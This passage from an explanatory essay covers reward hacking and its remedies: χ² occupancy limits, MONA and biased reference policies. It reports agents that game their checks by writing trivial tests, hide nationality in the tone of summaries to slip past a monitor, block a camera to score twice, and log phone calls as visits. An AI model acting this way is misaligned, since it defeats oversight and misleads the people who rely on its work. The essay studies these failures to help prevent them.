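*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) deals with sequences by comparing two policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes a particular action there. A limit on actions alone can miss important differences. In the paper's simulation of a diabetes patient, an agent gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy because insulin costs money. Each dose looked almost normal, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A limit based on the occupancy measure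 would penalise the agent for reaching those glucose levels.

Laidlaw and colleagues also define reward hacking differently from Skalse and colleagues, who counted every disagreement between two rewards. Laidlaw's definition requires the formula to be correlated with the true reward across the situations that the reference policy normally reaches. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a formula scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy does. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys while people drive normally, but it stops being one when an agent blocks the on-ramps.

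Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ formula gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

Gains are improvements over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The correlation between the formula and the true reward is r, which must be positive. χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance between policies, and it rises much faster than KL divergence when an agent does things that people rarely do. The theorem also requires that the agent never take an action that the reference policy would never take in the same situation.

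In the rota example with λ at 4, the formula gain is 0.73 and √χ² is 0.78, so the theorem rules out any loss of true value if r is above about 0.34. With λ at 1, the gain is 2.43 and √χ² is 3.83, and the same guarantee requires r above about 0.77. A designer who lets the agent stray further therefore needs a formula that follows the true goal more closely.

This protection depends on the true goal. If the goal combines health and acceptance, with β at 10 as in the earlier weighted sum, its correlation with health alone is 0.79, and even the agent with λ at 1 does no worse than the schedulers. If only acceptance matters, the correlation is −0.82, because fewer people accept the rotas that produce more health, and the theorem offers no protection. The theorem covers formulas that are a fair guide under ordinary conditions and fail at the extremes, but people who reject a moral principle may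 object to its ordinary results too.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five settings. The table shows the true reward in three of them. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Formula with no limit | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
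| χ² limit on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

Training on the formula alone was disastrous in all three simulations. The occupancy limit prevented this and achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control. In the pandemic simulation, it prevented harm but achieved little of the possible benefit. The two kinds of limit are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its answer doesn't lead to later situations. In that setting, the χ² version scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty scored 16.81.

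These figures use whichever strength of each limit scored best on the true reward. A designer with a disputed moral rule has no true reward score with which to make that choice. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) also points out that the theory compares a single formula with the true reward, whereas many systems add several signals together and can fail because of how those signals interact.

Rewarding closeness to human writing can also go wrong. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports experiments on training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow instructions that a program can check.

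| Training | Instructions satisfied | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Checkable rule alone | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Rule plus a bonus for likely text | 36.8 | 1.91 |
| Rule plus a bonus only within a range of likelihood | 28.8 | 4.01 |

Likelihood here is the probability a reference model assigns to the text. With an unlimited bonus for likely text, the model wrote answers more than three times as long as before, and their quality fell further. Setting a floor and a ceiling on the bonus preserved quality but eliminated about two-thirds of the improvement in following instructions.

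*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of unusual answers when the reward model's estimate for them is uncertain, without restricting the policy itself. This could help when a learned reward is unreliable in unfamiliar cases. It would not affect "near only", because its 36 units of health are certain.

### Approving one step at a time

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly across the board would cost too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. It describes a more selective alternative that limits how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it, while MONA credits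 it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of the step's future value

The overseer can be a person, a written formula or a model trained on people's judgements. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens after the step. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer rates as useful.

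The earlier agent that talked residents into accepting "near only" shows the difference. Ordinary training would reinforce the persuasive conversations because they later raised the agent's best score from 40 to 43. Under MONA, a conversation earns only what the overseer thinks it is worth, so the agent has no reason to use it to win acceptance for a rota it will choose later. But MONA would not prevent the original conflict over the rota, because choosing "near only" takes a single step and is rewarded immediately.

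Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as a strategy that needs at least two steps to exploit the reward. They tested MONA in three settings designed to produce such hacks, using the same step-by-step rewards for both kinds of training.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points for each test the program passed. A separate reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned fewer points in training but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

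In the second, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a $5,000 loan to a Welsh teacher as relatively small, but called the amount "still significant" when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English". The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its decisions.

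A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, but this penalty did not cause the model to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. The episode should end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two and score twice. Heath (2026) reanalysed the original data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In that data, an agent trained normally blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while an agent trained with MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

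### What the overseer cannot foresee

These results depend on the overseer judging steps in advance. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a seemingly more objective form of approval in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and decide on the loan, then used the result as the approval score. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because this influenced the copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works.

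Approval that doesn't depend on results protects against bad plans that nobody understands, but it can also keep the agent from learning good ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since human experts did not see its value in advance. Similarly, the nurse's agent might find that one long visit to the distant patient this week would prevent a hospital stay next month. If the overseer didn't see the connection, training would not reinforce the visit.

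The agent could explain its reasons first. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent may learn to give explanations that merely sound good. Their analysis also shows that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever approves its current step. Moral advice has changed people's judgements even when it came without reasons, which suggests that such influence could be easy.

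In practice, the overseer would often be a model trained to predict human approval, as in RLHF. Heath tested simple models of this kind in the camera setting. With the best one, the agent was never observed blocking the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each version only once. An agent that rarely pushes a box anywhere has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

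The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for multi-step deception. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face as it happened. The attack was not a catastrophe, but it makes relying on detection look less safe.

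### When past practice or the overseer is unjust

All these methods use people's behaviour or judgement as a standard, and so they can preserve people's faults. Take the residents who want the nurse to visit their street before a poorer one. Suppose that the schedulers have given them priority on 95% of days, although visiting the poorer street first would produce 2 more units of health. The rule for the KL charge then gives the following results:

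| | Poorer street first | Residents' street first |
|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 5% | 95% |
| λ = 4 | 8% | 92% |
| λ = 1 | 28% | 72% |

The written rule would have corrected the unfairness, but the penalty largely prevents that. If the schedulers had never visited the poorer street first, no value of λ would let the agent start doing so. The same penalty that protects the distant patient from a harsh welfare formula also keeps a fair formula from ending a privileged street's advantage. It works the same way in both cases because π₀ records only how often people did something, not whether they were right to do it.

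How often schedulers choose a rota is also a poor measure of whether stakeholders accept it. Schedulers may have used equal shares on most days because that was easiest to plan, or favoured one street because its residents complained the loudest. A designer who wants to keep the agent close to what people accept has to ask the people affected what they accept, including those whom past practice served badly.

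MONA has an advantage here because it does not copy past decisions. In the loan experiment, the outcome data favoured discrimination, and the agent avoided it because training did not reward the summary for its effect on the later decision. But the researchers had decided beforehand that nationality should not count. If an overseer thought it should count, they could approve summaries that mentioned it, and MONA would train the agent to write them.

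An overseer with good values can still miss what an agent is doing. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay, observes that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught. An overseer who sees only the finished rota may approve a day of short visits without knowing that the agent has recorded phone calls as visits. Because that deception happens within a single step, an agent that looks less far ahead is still rewarded for it.

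Designers can correct a reference policy before they use it. If the clinic deletes every "near only" day from the schedulers' record, the agent with λ at 4 chooses the two-hour rota 61% of the time and equal shares 39%. Average acceptance rises from 72% to 84%, and average health falls from 31.5 units to 30.5. The distant patient now gets a visit every day, because the agent can never choose an option with a reference probability of zero. The designer has in effect written a rule that nobody may go without care, and has to defend it like any other moral rule.
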